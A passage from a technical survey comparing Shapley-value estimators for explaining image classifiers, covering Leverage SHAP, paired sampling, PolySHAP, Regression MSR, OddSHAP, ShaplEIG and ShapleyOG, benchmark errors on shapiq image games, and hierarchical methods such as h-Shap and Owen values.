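KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities favour coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With 196 patches, about 17% of the draws have one patch visible or one patch hidden, and coalitions of size 1 are drawn about 49 times as often as coalitions of size 98. Musco and Witter accept the intuition that nearly empty and nearly complete coalitions matter more to the Shapley values, but they call the exact choice of probabilities a heuristic.

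Their alternative, Leverage SHAP, samples by leverage score. In a regression, the leverage score of an observation is the amount by which its own prediction would move if the observed value rose by one unit. Observations with high scores carry information that the others do not duplicate. Computing these scores normally requires the full table of observations, which here has almost $2^n$ rows. Musco and Witter proved that the answer has a simple form:

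$$\ell_S=\binom{n}{|S|}^{-1}$$

Coalitions of the same size have equal leverage, and their leverages sum to 1. To sample by leverage, the analyst therefore picks a size s from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. Each squared error needs a weight of 1/(s(n − s)) so that the sample represents the original least-squares problem. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions more often, while Leverage SHAP draws all sizes equally often and gives those coalitions more weight in the regression.

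With this change, on the order of n log n + n/ε evaluations are enough, for a fixed chance of failure, to bring the squared error of the fit over all coalitions within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible. Musco and Witter use this guarantee to bound the errors of the scores. The guarantee is strongest when v is close to additive. If regions interact strongly, even the best additive fit has a large error, so the scores can still be poor when the fit is close to the best possible. Later work has established similar guarantees for KernelSHAP.

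Solving the regression adds little computation to the model runs. For m evaluations and n patches, it takes on the order of mn² arithmetic steps. With 2,000 evaluations and 196 patches, that is about 77 million steps, fewer than a single run of a typical image classifier takes.

Both estimators also improve when they never evaluate the same coalition twice. If the expected number of draws for some size exceeds the number of coalitions of that size, the analyst can evaluate them all. With 16 regions and 2,000 evaluations, Leverage SHAP draws an average of about 133 coalitions per size. Sizes 1 and 15 have 16 coalitions each, and sizes 2 and 14 have 120 each, so the analyst can evaluate all 272 and use the rest of the budget for sizes 3 to 13. With 196 patches and the same budget, the average is only about ten draws per size, which is too few to cover any size completely.

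### Why pairing works

Paired sampling evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, or follows each removal cycle with one in the reverse order. It needs no extra computation, and experiments had long shown that it reduces error, but a general explanation came only in 2026. The explanation starts by splitting the value function in two. Write $\bar S$ for the complement of S, the regions that S leaves hidden:

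$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}{2}$$

The two parts add up to v. If the visible and hidden regions trade places, the odd part changes sign and the even part stays the same. The three-region example has four pairs of complements:

| Visible regions | A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Output on the complement | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
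| Odd part | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| Even part | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. To see this, take a coalition S without region i, and let T be the set of all regions that are neither in S nor i itself. Adding i to T gives the complement of S, and T is the complement of S with i. For the even part, then,

$$v_{\text{even}}(T\cup\{i\})-v_{\text{even}}(T)=v_{\text{even}}(S)-v_{\text{even}}(S\cup\{i\})$$

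The marginal contribution of i to T is the negative of its marginal contribution to S. T has n − |S| − 1 regions, and the Shapley formula gives each coalition of this size the same weight as each coalition of size |S|. The two contributions therefore cancel, as does every other such pair. By linearity, the Shapley values of v equal those of its odd part.

Pairing removes the even part from the data in the same way. If region i joins S in one order, it joins T in the reverse order, and the average of its two contributions is exactly its contribution to the odd part. In the example:

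| Order of appearance | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0.30** | **0** |

These are the exact Shapley values, obtained with six evaluations instead of eight. Any other order and its reverse would give them too. Pairing also corrects the error in the small KernelSHAP sample that gave C a score of 0.20. Adding the complements of A alone and B alone changes the fitted scores to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.

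The result is exact because the odd part of this game is additive. Restoring A always raises the odd part by 0.50, and restoring B always raises it by 0.30. A and B have a joint effect of 0.20, whose odd part is 0.10 when both are visible, zero when only one is, and −0.10 when neither is. Restoring each region therefore adds 0.10, whichever is restored first. The same is true of any joint effect between two regions.

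With three-way effects, the odd part is no longer additive. In the earlier example, where three regions raise the output by 0.30 only together, the odd part is −0.15 with none of them visible, zero with one or two, and 0.15 with all three. Averaging one order with its reverse therefore gives 0.15 to the regions restored first and last and 0 to the middle one, instead of the Shapley value of 0.10 each. Pairing still reduces the standard error for each region to about 0.07, compared with 0.10 for two independent orders.

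Pairing can also waste evaluations. Suppose a classifier recognises an object from any two of its three parts, so the output is 0.10 with none or one visible and 0.90 with two or three. Apart from a constant, this game is entirely odd. Region B gets the whole rise of 0.80 in the order A, B, C and again in the reverse order, so the reverse order adds no information. An independent order could have added some, because it might have started or ended with B. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* also notes that pairing is not always better, since m evaluations yield only m/2 separate observations of the odd part.

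One order of the players and its reverse give exact Shapley values for games whose joint effects involve at most two players. The SHAP software library's documentation had stated this, but Mayer and Wüthrich found no proof in the literature and supplied one. They also proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for these games. It needs only n − 1 coalitions and their complements, provided that these determine a unique fit.

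They also found that removal cycles have two properties that KernelSHAP lacks. If a game splits into groups of players with no joint effects between groups, a removal cycle gives each group its correct total, and pairing an order with its reverse makes the scores exact inside any group with at most two-way effects. In a five-player game of this kind, two players had exact values of −0.815 and −0.183. One order and its reverse reproduced both, while paired KernelSHAP gave −0.859 for the first after 100 sampled pairs. The other three players had a three-way effect. For them, the single pair of orders gave the correct total, but the individual scores were far off, with 1.48 for a player whose exact value was 0.60. For photographs, this favours removal cycles if distant parts of the image affect the output independently.

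Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extended the explanation to games with joint effects of any size. They proved that paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the scores it would have returned with a term for every pair of regions in its surrogate. The analyst gets the benefit of those terms without having to fit them. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* then gave the general reason. Suppose the surrogate's error on S is a + b, where a is the odd part of the error and b the even part. The error on the complement is b − a, and the squared errors add up to

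$$(a+b)^2+(b-a)^2=2a^2+2b^2$$

No term contains both a and b, so least squares fits the odd and even parts separately, and a poor fit to the even part cannot affect the scores.

### Adding joint effects to the surrogate

PolySHAP replaces the additive surrogate with a polynomial, which has extra terms for chosen groups of regions. A group's term counts only if all its regions are visible. Once the method has fitted a coefficient $\alpha_T$ for each group T, including groups of one, the surrogate's Shapley values follow directly:

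$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\alpha_T}{|T|}$$

This is the equal split of joint effects described earlier. In the example, the coefficients are 0.40 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.20 for A and B together.

The estimates are consistent for any choice of groups, as long as the polynomial includes the single regions and the method keeps KernelSHAP's weights and constraint. KernelSHAP finds the additive function nearest to v, with distance measured by the weights. PolySHAP first finds the nearest polynomial, then takes its Shapley values, which give the additive function nearest to that polynomial. Because every additive function is also a polynomial of the chosen form, both methods reach the same additive function when all coalitions are evaluated, and it gives the exact Shapley values. With only a sample of coalitions, the polynomial can fit v more closely than an additive function can, which leaves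 less error.

Its main cost is the number of coefficients, since PolySHAP needs more evaluations than it has terms:

| Terms in the surrogate | 16 regions | 196 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Single regions | 16 | 196 |
| Singles and pairs | 136 | 19,306 |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 696 | 1,255,086 |

With paired sampling, KernelSHAP already accounts for pair terms, so PolySHAP has to include triples to improve on it. A budget of 2,000 evaluations is enough to do this for 16 regions. For 196 patches, the analyst could add only a small selection of triples, and the basic method does not identify the important ones. Regression time also grows with the square of the number of terms. PolySHAP therefore suits images with few regions, where joint effects of three or four regions explain most of what the additive surrogate misses.

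### Boosted trees and the need for a correction

Gradient-boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. They can pick up joint effects without the analyst having to list candidate groups, and an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes their exact Shapley values quickly. But the trees' Shapley values may differ from those of v, no matter how many coalitions the analyst evaluates.

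A surrogate tree that can split only once, on whether one region is visible, shows the problem. Fitted to all eight coalitions of the example, it splits on A and predicts 0.70 if A is visible and 0.20 if not. Its Shapley values are 0.50 for A and zero for B, whose exact value is 0.30. More evaluations cannot correct this because all eight coalitions have already been used. KernelSHAP's surrogate is also too simple for v, but its weights and constraint make the errors cancel in the scores, which ordinary tree fitting does not ensure. Boosted trees are far more flexible than a single split, so their error is usually much smaller, but limits on their depth and number can still leave some error at any budget.

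Regression MSR, from Witter and colleagues, removes this error with a correction. By linearity, the Shapley values of v are those of the surrogate f plus those of the residual v − f, the part that the surrogate misses:

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

The method computes the first term exactly and estimates the second with MSR. For the single-split tree, the residual has Shapley values of 0, 0.30 and 0, which are the amounts missing from the surrogate's values. The noise of MSR has little effect here because it depends on the squared residuals instead of the squared outputs. The corrected estimate is consistent even if the trees fit badly, though a bad fit makes it noisy.

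If the method trains and corrects the trees on the same evaluations, the estimate is still biased. Trees fit the coalitions they have seen more closely than the rest, so the residuals are too small and the correction falls short. Cross-fitting removes this bias by dividing the evaluations into, say, ten parts. The method trains a separate surrogate on each set of nine parts, corrects it on the remaining part and averages the ten results, which are unbiased. This requires training ten tree models instead of one. Witter and colleagues found the single-model version 2.6 to 9.9 times faster and recommend it when running time matters most. If the surrogate is additive, the correction to a single model is always zero, and Regression MSR reduces to Leverage SHAP.

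### Fitting only the odd part

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* introduces OddSHAP, which combines a tree model with a consistent regression. PolySHAP's polynomial terms mix odd and even parts, so OddSHAP uses Fourier terms instead, which allow the even parts to be dropped. The term for a group T of regions equals 1 if an even number of them are visible and −1 if an odd number are. A term is odd exactly when its group has an odd number of regions, so groups with an even number can be left out without affecting the Shapley values.

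The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample coalitions in pairs and evaluate them.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs, and pick the groups of three, five or more regions whose odd Fourier terms are largest in the tree model.
3. Fit those terms and the terms for single regions to the odd part of v by weighted least squares, and compute the Shapley values of the result.

The trees only select the terms, and the regression computes the scores. A poor selection reduces accuracy at a given budget, but the regression is consistent for any selection, so the error still approaches zero as the number of evaluations grows. The method assumes that a few joint effects matter and that the trees can find them.

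By default, OddSHAP fits one term for every ten evaluations. With 2,000 evaluations and 16 regions, it has 200 terms and can use 184 of them for joint effects. With 196 patches, single regions take up 196 terms and leave only four for joint effects. With fewer than ten evaluations per region, or 1,960 for 196 patches, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the trees' Shapley values without correcting them, so its estimates have the same weakness as those of any uncorrected surrogate.

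Pairing halves the number of rows in the regression, but the number of terms grows with the evaluation budget, so fitting time grows with the cube of the budget. Ten times as many evaluations would take about a thousand times as long to fit, so the OddSHAP paper recommends capping the number of terms at large budgets.

### Choosing the next coalition from earlier results

All the estimators so far choose coalitions by rules that treat the regions alike. If half a photograph is plain sky that has no effect on the output, they keep evaluating coalitions that differ only in which patches of sky are visible. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier evaluations to decide which coalition to evaluate next.

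Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each unknown output a predicted value and an uncertainty, and also states how strongly any two outputs are related. In ShaplEIG, that relation depends on the regions in which two coalitions differ:

$$k(S,S')=\sigma^2\prod_{j\,:\,S,\,S'\text{ differ in }j}\beta_j$$

Here σ² sets the overall scale, and each β lies between 0 and 1. The method estimates all of these settings from the outputs. In the three-region example, $\beta_C$ would move towards 1, because hiding C makes no difference. The model would then treat "A and B" and "A, B and C" as nearly the same image, so evaluating the second after the first, or the first after the second, would add almost no information. Regions that matter get smaller values of β.

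Since Shapley values are weighted sums of outputs, the model also gives them a joint normal distribution, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes their uncertainty. ShaplEIG starts with n + 1 coalitions sampled by leverage and then repeats a cycle. It calculates the expected information gain of up to 1,024 candidate coalitions, evaluates the best one and updates the model. The gain measures how much the evaluation would reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together:

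$$\text{EIG}=\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det\Sigma_{\text{before}}}{\det\Sigma_{\text{after}}}$$

This criterion differs from choosing the coalition with the least certain output, because an output can be very uncertain and still provide little information about the scores.

The method can calculate the gain before running the classifier because, for fixed settings, the covariance depends on which coalitions were evaluated and not on the outputs. Earlier results therefore influence the choice only through the estimates of σ and β. If the method never refitted them, it could choose every coalition in advance. Rundel and colleagues expect the largest gains in lopsided games, where a few regions produce most of the joint effects. Adapting the choice of coalitions helps little if all regions behave alike.

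ShaplEIG needs no correction, because a Gaussian process without noise passes through every output it is fitted to and is exact once all coalitions have been evaluated. But it does far more computation than the other estimators. Computing the gain directly would involve every pair of coalitions. A mathematical shortcut reduces this to the order of n⁴ + t³ steps after t evaluations, but the method repeats these steps and the refit for each new coalition. In the tests for its successor, ShapleyOG, a run to 2,048 evaluations took up to 23 hours.

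*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same criterion but reduces the computation in four ways. It evaluates coalitions in pairs and models only the odd part of v. For given settings, this yields the same distribution of Shapley values as the full model from half as many data points, and makes the slowest matrix step up to eight times faster. ShapleyOG refits the settings only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, and updates the gains between refits instead of recalculating them. It also replaces the n⁴ calculation with a numerical integral that can run in parallel and is faster if the analyst accepts an approximation. In a game with 1,024 players, using eight integration points instead of more than 500 selected the same coalitions and cut the time for this part from 12 minutes to 14 seconds.

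Together these changes made ShapleyOG 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG in 15 games, with about the same accuracy on average. Refitting less often could also help with image classifiers. Between refits, the choice of pairs does not depend on the classifier's outputs, so an analyst could select every pair up to the next refit and run those images as one batch. ShaplEIG does not allow this because it refits constantly.

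The remaining overhead is under a minute for up to 1,024 evaluations in games of up to 111 players, and about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations in the larger games. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the classifier's speed. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner, but at 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time. Many image classifiers take well under 0.1 seconds per image on a graphics processor, especially in batches, so adaptive choice is more useful for very large models or models with a fee per query.

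## Benchmarks on images whose exact values are known

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact Shapley values, so the test images can have only a few regions. The usual benchmark divides each image into 14 or 16 regions, runs the classifier once on every coalition and stores the outputs in a table. The exact values are calculated from this table with the Shapley formula. Estimators also look up outputs in the table instead of running the classifier, so researchers can compare many methods at many budgets using the same outputs.

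Most of these tables come from an open-source library that Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) describe in *shapiq*. It stores complete tables for games with up to 16 players. Three of its games use 30 photographs each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images:

| Classifier | Regions | Coalitions per image |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a convolutional network | 14 superpixels | 16,384 |
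| Vision transformer | 9 patches | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 16 patches | 65,536 |

Building the 16-patch game alone took almost two million classifier runs. The experiments below rely heavily on these tables, so their results do not come from independent samples of photographs.

### Measures of error

The most common measure is the mean squared error, the average over regions of the squared difference between the estimated and exact scores. It depends on the scale of the scores, which makes it hard to compare across images and classifiers. The normalised version divides by the size of the exact scores:

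$$\text{NMSE}=\frac{\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}{\sum_i\phi_i^2}$$

Its square root is a relative error. An NMSE of 0.01 means that the errors, taken together, are 10% as large as the scores.

Neither measure shows whether the estimator ranks the regions correctly. Suppose three regions have exact scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.09. Overestimating either the first or the third by 0.02 gives the same squared error, but only overestimating the third changes the order, by moving it into second place. Muschalik and colleagues therefore also report precision at five, the share of the five highest-scoring regions that an estimator identifies. It is easy to score well on this measure in small games, because picking five regions at random gives an average of 31% with 16 regions and 56% with nine.

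### A vision transformer at 1,705 evaluations

Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP and its rivals on the 16-patch game, in which the regions form a 4 by 4 grid. One of their comparisons used 1,705 evaluations for each of 30 predictions. That is 2.6% of all coalitions, or enough for 113 removal cycles. The average errors were:

| Estimator | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.011 |
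| Boosted trees without correction | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0068 |
| PolySHAP with pairs and triples | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0062 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0059 |
| OddSHAP | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0036 |
| Regression MSR | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0032 |

If the output is a probability, the 16 scores add up to at most 1 and average at most about 0.06. An error of 0.011 after 113 cycles is therefore more than a sixth of the average score. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of cycles, so matching Regression MSR would take about 12 times as many cycles, or roughly 20,000 evaluations, which is nearly a third of the whole table.

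The difference between Regression MSR and OddSHAP is too small to matter. Regression MSR has the lower mean error, and OddSHAP has the slightly lower median, 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ against 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. Both are clearly more accurate than Leverage SHAP, whose additive surrogate has no terms for joint effects.

Adding such terms does not always help. PolySHAP fitted 696 terms, with fewer than three evaluations for each, and did slightly worse than Leverage SHAP. By default, OddSHAP uses only 171 terms at this budget, chosen with the help of boosted trees. The trees alone are not enough either. Without its correction for the part of the output that the trees miss, Regression MSR had more than four times the error.

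Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a fixed design that assumes joint effects of five or more regions are zero. It was among the most accurate methods for several tree models on tabular data, but on the vision transformer its mean squared error was 5.3 × 10⁻⁴, over four times that of permutation sampling. They attribute the high error to joint effects among many regions, which were much stronger in the neural networks than in the tree models in a separate analysis.

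### Three classifiers from 256 to 8,192 evaluations

Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG, the faster of the two adaptive estimators, on three image games. The first two were the ResNet18 game and the 16-patch game from shapiq. The third used new tables they built for DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, with a linear classifier on top and 16 patches per image. Each game again had 30 images.

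The table converts their normalised errors into relative errors by taking square roots. All figures are percentages, averaged over images with the geometric mean.

| Game and evaluations | ShapleyOG | OddSHAP | Regression MSR | Leverage SHAP | KernelSHAP | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 256 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 14 | 21 | 24 |
| ResNet18, 2,048 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
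| ResNet18, 8,192 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Vision transformer, 256 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 22 | 36 | 40 |
| Vision transformer, 2,048 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 11 | 13 |
| Vision transformer, 8,192 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| DINOv2, 256 | 19 | 19 | 18 | 26 | 46 | 40 |
| DINOv2, 2,048 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 12 | 13 |
| DINOv2, 8,192 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

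Changing the estimator can reduce error as much as a large increase in the number of evaluations. On the vision transformer, permutation sampling needed 8,192 evaluations to reach a relative error of 6.5%. Leverage SHAP had a lower error with 2,048 evaluations, and OddSHAP and Regression MSR did so with 1,024.

ShapleyOG had the lowest error on ResNet18 and the vision transformer at every budget. But on DINOv2, Regression MSR was more accurate than ShapleyOG at 256 and 8,192 evaluations and tied with it at 4,096. OddSHAP was also marginally better than ShapleyOG at 256. Rundel and colleagues do not know which properties of a game cause this difference.

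The geometric mean also makes ShapleyOG look better on DINOv2 than the ordinary mean does, because it gives little weight to images with unusually large errors. With the ordinary mean, ShapleyOG's NMSE at 256 evaluations is 0.075, compared with 0.050 for OddSHAP and 0.043 for Regression MSR. Its mean error is also higher than both methods' at 512 evaluations, and higher than Regression MSR's at 4,096. A user who explains one image and wants to avoid a large error may prefer Regression MSR for a model like DINOv2.

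Rundel and colleagues ran Leverage SHAP with paired sampling and KernelSHAP without it, so part of the gap between the two methods comes from the pairing and not from how they choose coalition sizes.

Even the ranking of the simpler methods depends on the classifier. With 512 or more evaluations, SVARM, which groups coalitions by size before averaging their outputs, had about three times the squared error of Leverage SHAP on ResNet18 but almost the same error on DINOv2. Muschalik and colleagues had found a larger version of this pattern across their 100 benchmark games, where regression methods such as KernelSHAP did best at explaining single predictions and methods that group by size did best at valuing training data. They suggest that grouping helps when the size of a coalition strongly affects its value. DINOv2's output may depend more than ResNet18's on how much of the image is visible,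 but the experiments did not test this.

### When adaptive selection saves time

Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG's extra computation is worthwhile, on average, when an evaluation takes 0.1 seconds or more. They averaged over 14 games, most of them tabular.

The threshold for a particular image classifier can be well above or below that average. On ResNet18, ShapleyOG was more accurate with 1,024 evaluations than OddSHAP or Regression MSR with 2,048. Its own computation took about 24 seconds for a run of 2,048 evaluations on four processor threads. Saving 1,024 evaluations therefore makes up for that time if each evaluation takes more than about 0.02 seconds.

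On DINOv2, ShapleyOG's own computation took 41 seconds for 2,048 evaluations. Regression MSR would need only about 170 more evaluations to reach the same error, based on interpolation between the published budgets. ShapleyOG therefore saves time only if each evaluation takes more than about 0.24 seconds. This threshold is somewhat lower once Regression MSR's own computation is included.

### ShaplEIG at up to 512 evaluations

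ShaplEIG, the slower predecessor of ShapleyOG, is designed for very small budgets. Rundel and colleagues tested it on all three shapiq image games with up to 512 evaluations, alongside 12 games from other fields. They used paired sampling for the competing methods, which makes the comparison with KernelSHAP fairer than the one above. Across the 15 games, ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and Regression MSR at nearly every budget. Only Regression MSR sometimes came close. In the nine-patch game, 512 evaluations cover every coalition, so the result at that budget shows only that ShaplEIG reaches the exact answer when it has all the data.

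To test whether ShaplEIG's advantage came from its choice of coalitions or from its surrogate, a Gaussian process, Rundel and colleagues kept the surrogate and changed the selection rule. Sampling by leverage sometimes came close to ShaplEIG but was consistently less accurate. Choosing the coalition with the most uncertain output was often worse than choosing at random. Selecting coalitions for the information they provide about the Shapley values therefore contributes to ShaplEIG's accuracy, at least when these games are taken together.

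The later ShapleyOG experiments included a version of ShaplEIG written for them. On the vision transformer, with 2,048 evaluations, this version had an NMSE of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ and took 2.1 hours of computation, while ShapleyOG had an NMSE of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ and took 22 seconds. At 0.1 seconds per evaluation, running the classifier on all 65,536 coalitions would take 1.8 hours and give the exact Shapley values. For a game this small, ShaplEIG's computation is worthwhile only if evaluations are much slower or cost money.

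### From 16 regions to hundreds

The estimators that do best in these tests may not do best on a standard vision transformer, which has 196 patches, because the test budgets are large for the number of regions. With 16 regions, 1,705 evaluations are about 107 per region, and the same ratio for 196 patches would require almost 21,000. The largest budget, 8,192, covers half of the coalitions in the ResNet18 game and an eighth of those in the 16-patch games. With 196 patches, no practical budget covers a noticeable share of the coalitions.

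This probably helps explain why the best estimators improve so quickly. On the vision transformer, a 32-fold increase in evaluations, from 256 to 8,192, reduced the squared error of permutation sampling by a factor of 38, close to the factor of 32 that the square-root rule for standard errors predicts. The same increase reduced the squared error of Regression MSR by a factor of over 400. Its surrogate can fit much of a game with 65,536 coalitions from several thousand examples, but may fit far less of a game with $2^{196}$.

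The order of two estimators can reverse between small and large games, as it did in the ShapleyOG experiments. With 2,048 evaluations, Regression MSR had less than a third of Leverage SHAP's squared error in the 16-patch vision transformer game, but Leverage SHAP was more accurate, by factors of about 5 to 15, in all five games with between 64 and 111 features. Those five games explain tree models on tabular data, so the type of model changed along with the number of features. ShapleyOG was the most accurate method in all five, so its advantage is more likely to carry over to larger image games, although no image game of that size has exact values to confirm this.

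A low error on a coarse grid is also weak evidence that a detailed heatmap would be accurate. In the 4 by 4 games each region covers a sixteenth of the picture, so a small object and its surroundings usually share one score. The OddSHAP, ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG comparisons report squared error, but not how often the estimators rank the regions correctly or whether a viewer would notice the difference.

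### The fill behind the exact values

The exact values in a table hold only for the fill used to compute them. *SVARM-IQ* describes a ResNet18 game with the same 14-superpixel design as shapiq's, in which hidden superpixels turn grey, the average colour. The descriptions of the transformer games are less specific. Fumagalli and colleagues use the term "baseline imputation", which means replacing hidden patches with a fixed value but does not specify that value. Rundel and colleagues define the output of their image games, including DINOv2, as the one obtained when only the patches in the coalition are "retained". Neither description establishes whether the hidden patches are black, grey or something else, so the results are not evidence about black fill in particular.

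Even an estimator with no error reproduces the fill's effects on the classifier, including any missingness bias, which is a shift in the predictions caused by the fill itself. The benchmarks therefore cannot show whether the fill was sensible. They also don't show whether the ranking of estimators depends on the fill, which is possible because a fill that makes the output jump suddenly could create joint effects that some surrogates fit poorly. For many of its tabular games, shapiq offers two ways of replacing missing features, but it has only one version of each image game.

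## Spending fewer evaluations on full-size images

A 4 by 4 grid is too coarse to show which cell in a blood sample, or which part of an animal, led to a prediction. Users who need that detail have to score hundreds of patches or even single pixels, and at that scale the estimators tested above need many evaluations or become inaccurate. Some methods save evaluations by dividing only the parts of the image that matter, others by restoring thousands of pixels in one step, and others by training a network to predict the scores. Most of them return scores that differ slightly from Shapley values.

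### Dividing only the quarters that matter

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, introduced h-Shap for problems where a small object decides the label, such as one infected cell in a blood smear. The procedure is:

1. Divide the image into quarters and treat them as four players. Run the classifier on all 16 coalitions and compute the exact Shapley value of each quarter.
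2. Discard every quarter whose score does not exceed a threshold, which can be zero.
3. Divide each remaining quarter into four, hide everything outside it, and repeat steps 1 and 2.
4. Stop at a chosen minimum size. All the regions that remain receive equal scores, which add up to 1.

The fill is the average of the training images.

h-Shap assumes that the classifier outputs 1 whenever at least one important region is visible and 0 otherwise. A quarter that scores zero then contains nothing important, so h-Shap can safely discard it. The assumption also makes all important regions interchangeable, so if there are k of them, each has a Shapley value of 1/k by symmetry. h-Shap returns exactly these values if it continues down to single regions.

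For n regions, the method needs at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ evaluations. On a 16 by 16 grid with one important patch, this is four rounds of 16, or 64 evaluations. A single removal cycle on the same grid takes 257. Dividing every part of the grid takes 1,360.

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks in which the target's location was known:

- **Crosses.** Images of 100 by 120 pixels contained small coloured shapes, and the classifier had to detect whether any was a cross.
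- **Malaria.** Blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels were positive if they contained at least one cell at a particular stage of infection.
- **Traffic lights.** Street scenes of 960 by 1,280 pixels were positive if they contained a green light.

Accuracy here is the F1 score, which is high only if the explanation highlights most of the target and little else. On all three tasks, h-Shap was more accurate than the other Shapley-based methods and 10 to 100 times faster. Only Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations and gradients, was faster, but it was less accurate.

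All three tasks suit the assumption because their labels depend on whether the image contains at least one target. The assumption can still fail if the regions become too small. In the malaria images, the explanations failed at 5 by 5 pixels because the classifier cannot recognise a cell from a piece that small. A target that crosses the border between quarters can cause a similar problem. Teneggi and colleagues suggest shifting the grid and averaging the results to reduce it.

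Joint effects between distant regions are harder to handle. Suppose a classifier recognises a bicycle only if both a wheel and the handlebars are visible, and these are in different quarters of the image. Both quarters get positive scores in the first round. In the next round, h-Shap divides the wheel's quarter with the handlebars hidden, so the output never changes and every part scores zero. The same happens when it divides the handlebars' quarter, and the final explanation is empty.

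### Owen values and the partition explainer

The SHAP library's partition explainer avoids this failure by testing each part of the image both with the other parts visible and with them hidden. It computes Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for games whose players belong to groups. While the Shapley value averages a player's contribution over all orders of the players, the Owen value uses only the orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively. Each player's contribution is therefore measured with every other group either completely visible or completely hidden.

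For an image, the groups come from a tree. The partition explainer cuts the image in half across its longer side, then halves each half, and can continue down to single pixels. *ShapBPT* gives the calculation as a recursive formula. If part T divides into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and Q is the set of regions outside T that are already visible, the value of a region i in $T_1$ is

$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

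The other half is hidden in the first term and visible in the second. When the recursion reaches a part that it does not divide further, it measures that part's marginal contribution to Q and spreads it evenly over the part's pixels. A patch reached after eight cuts gets the average of $2^8$, or 256, marginal contributions, while its Shapley value would require $2^{255}$.

Each cut takes two evaluations for every combination of other parts that are visible or hidden. Exact Owen values for a 16 by 16 grid therefore take far fewer evaluations than exact Shapley values, but many more than h-Shap needs:

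| Method on 256 patches | Reaching one patch | Reaching all patches |
|---|---|---|
| h-Shap | 64 | 1,360 |
| Owen values, every combination | 512 | 43,692 |
| One removal cycle | – | 257 |

The number of evaluations needed for the full Owen calculation grows with the square of the number of patches. In practice, the partition explainer repeatedly divides the part with the largest total score until it reaches its evaluation limit, then spreads the score of each undivided part evenly across that part. With 500 evaluations, it can make about 250 cuts. The result has no random noise, but it can be blurred where the method stopped early, and a part whose positive and negative effects cancel may never be divided.

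### When an Owen value differs from a Shapley value

In the earlier game, three regions, A, B and C, raise the output by 0.30 only when all three are visible. The region that appears last gets the whole 0.30, and each has a Shapley value of 0.10.

Now suppose that the first cut separates C from A and B. Only four orders keep A and B together:

| Order of appearance | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
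| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Owen value** | **0.075** | **0.075** | **0.15** |

C gets twice as much credit as A or B, although the classifier treats all three alike. The Owen value still has the efficiency property, but it guarantees equal treatment only between members of the same group and between whole groups. A cut that separates one part of an object from the rest can therefore make that part look more important.

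Owen and Shapley values are the same for any tree if the game is additive or has joint effects only between pairs of regions, because either region in a pair is equally likely to appear first. They can differ only when three or more regions have a joint effect. The OddSHAP experiments described earlier found strong joint effects among many regions in neural networks, so the choice of tree may matter considerably for image classifiers.

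### Cutting along the edges of objects

Rectangular cuts ignore the content of the image, so the partition explainer may need many of them to follow an object's outline. *ShapBPT* replaces the rectangles with a binary partition tree, which it builds from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region. The method repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance

$$\text{dist}=(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

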